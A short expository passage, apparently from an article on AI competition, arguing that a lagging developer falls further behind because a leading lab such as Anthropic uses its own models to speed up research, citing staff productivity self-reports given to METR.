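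The newest reason to think that lost time compounds is that a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones sooner. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, and the measured pace of Anthropic's progress has only about doubled. Even so, a developer that is a year behind Anthropic at this pace has missed about two years of progress at the earlier rate. It also lacks the models that are speeding up Anthropic's research. More compute would help it run more AI researchers, but they would only be as capable as the ones Anthropic had a year earlier.
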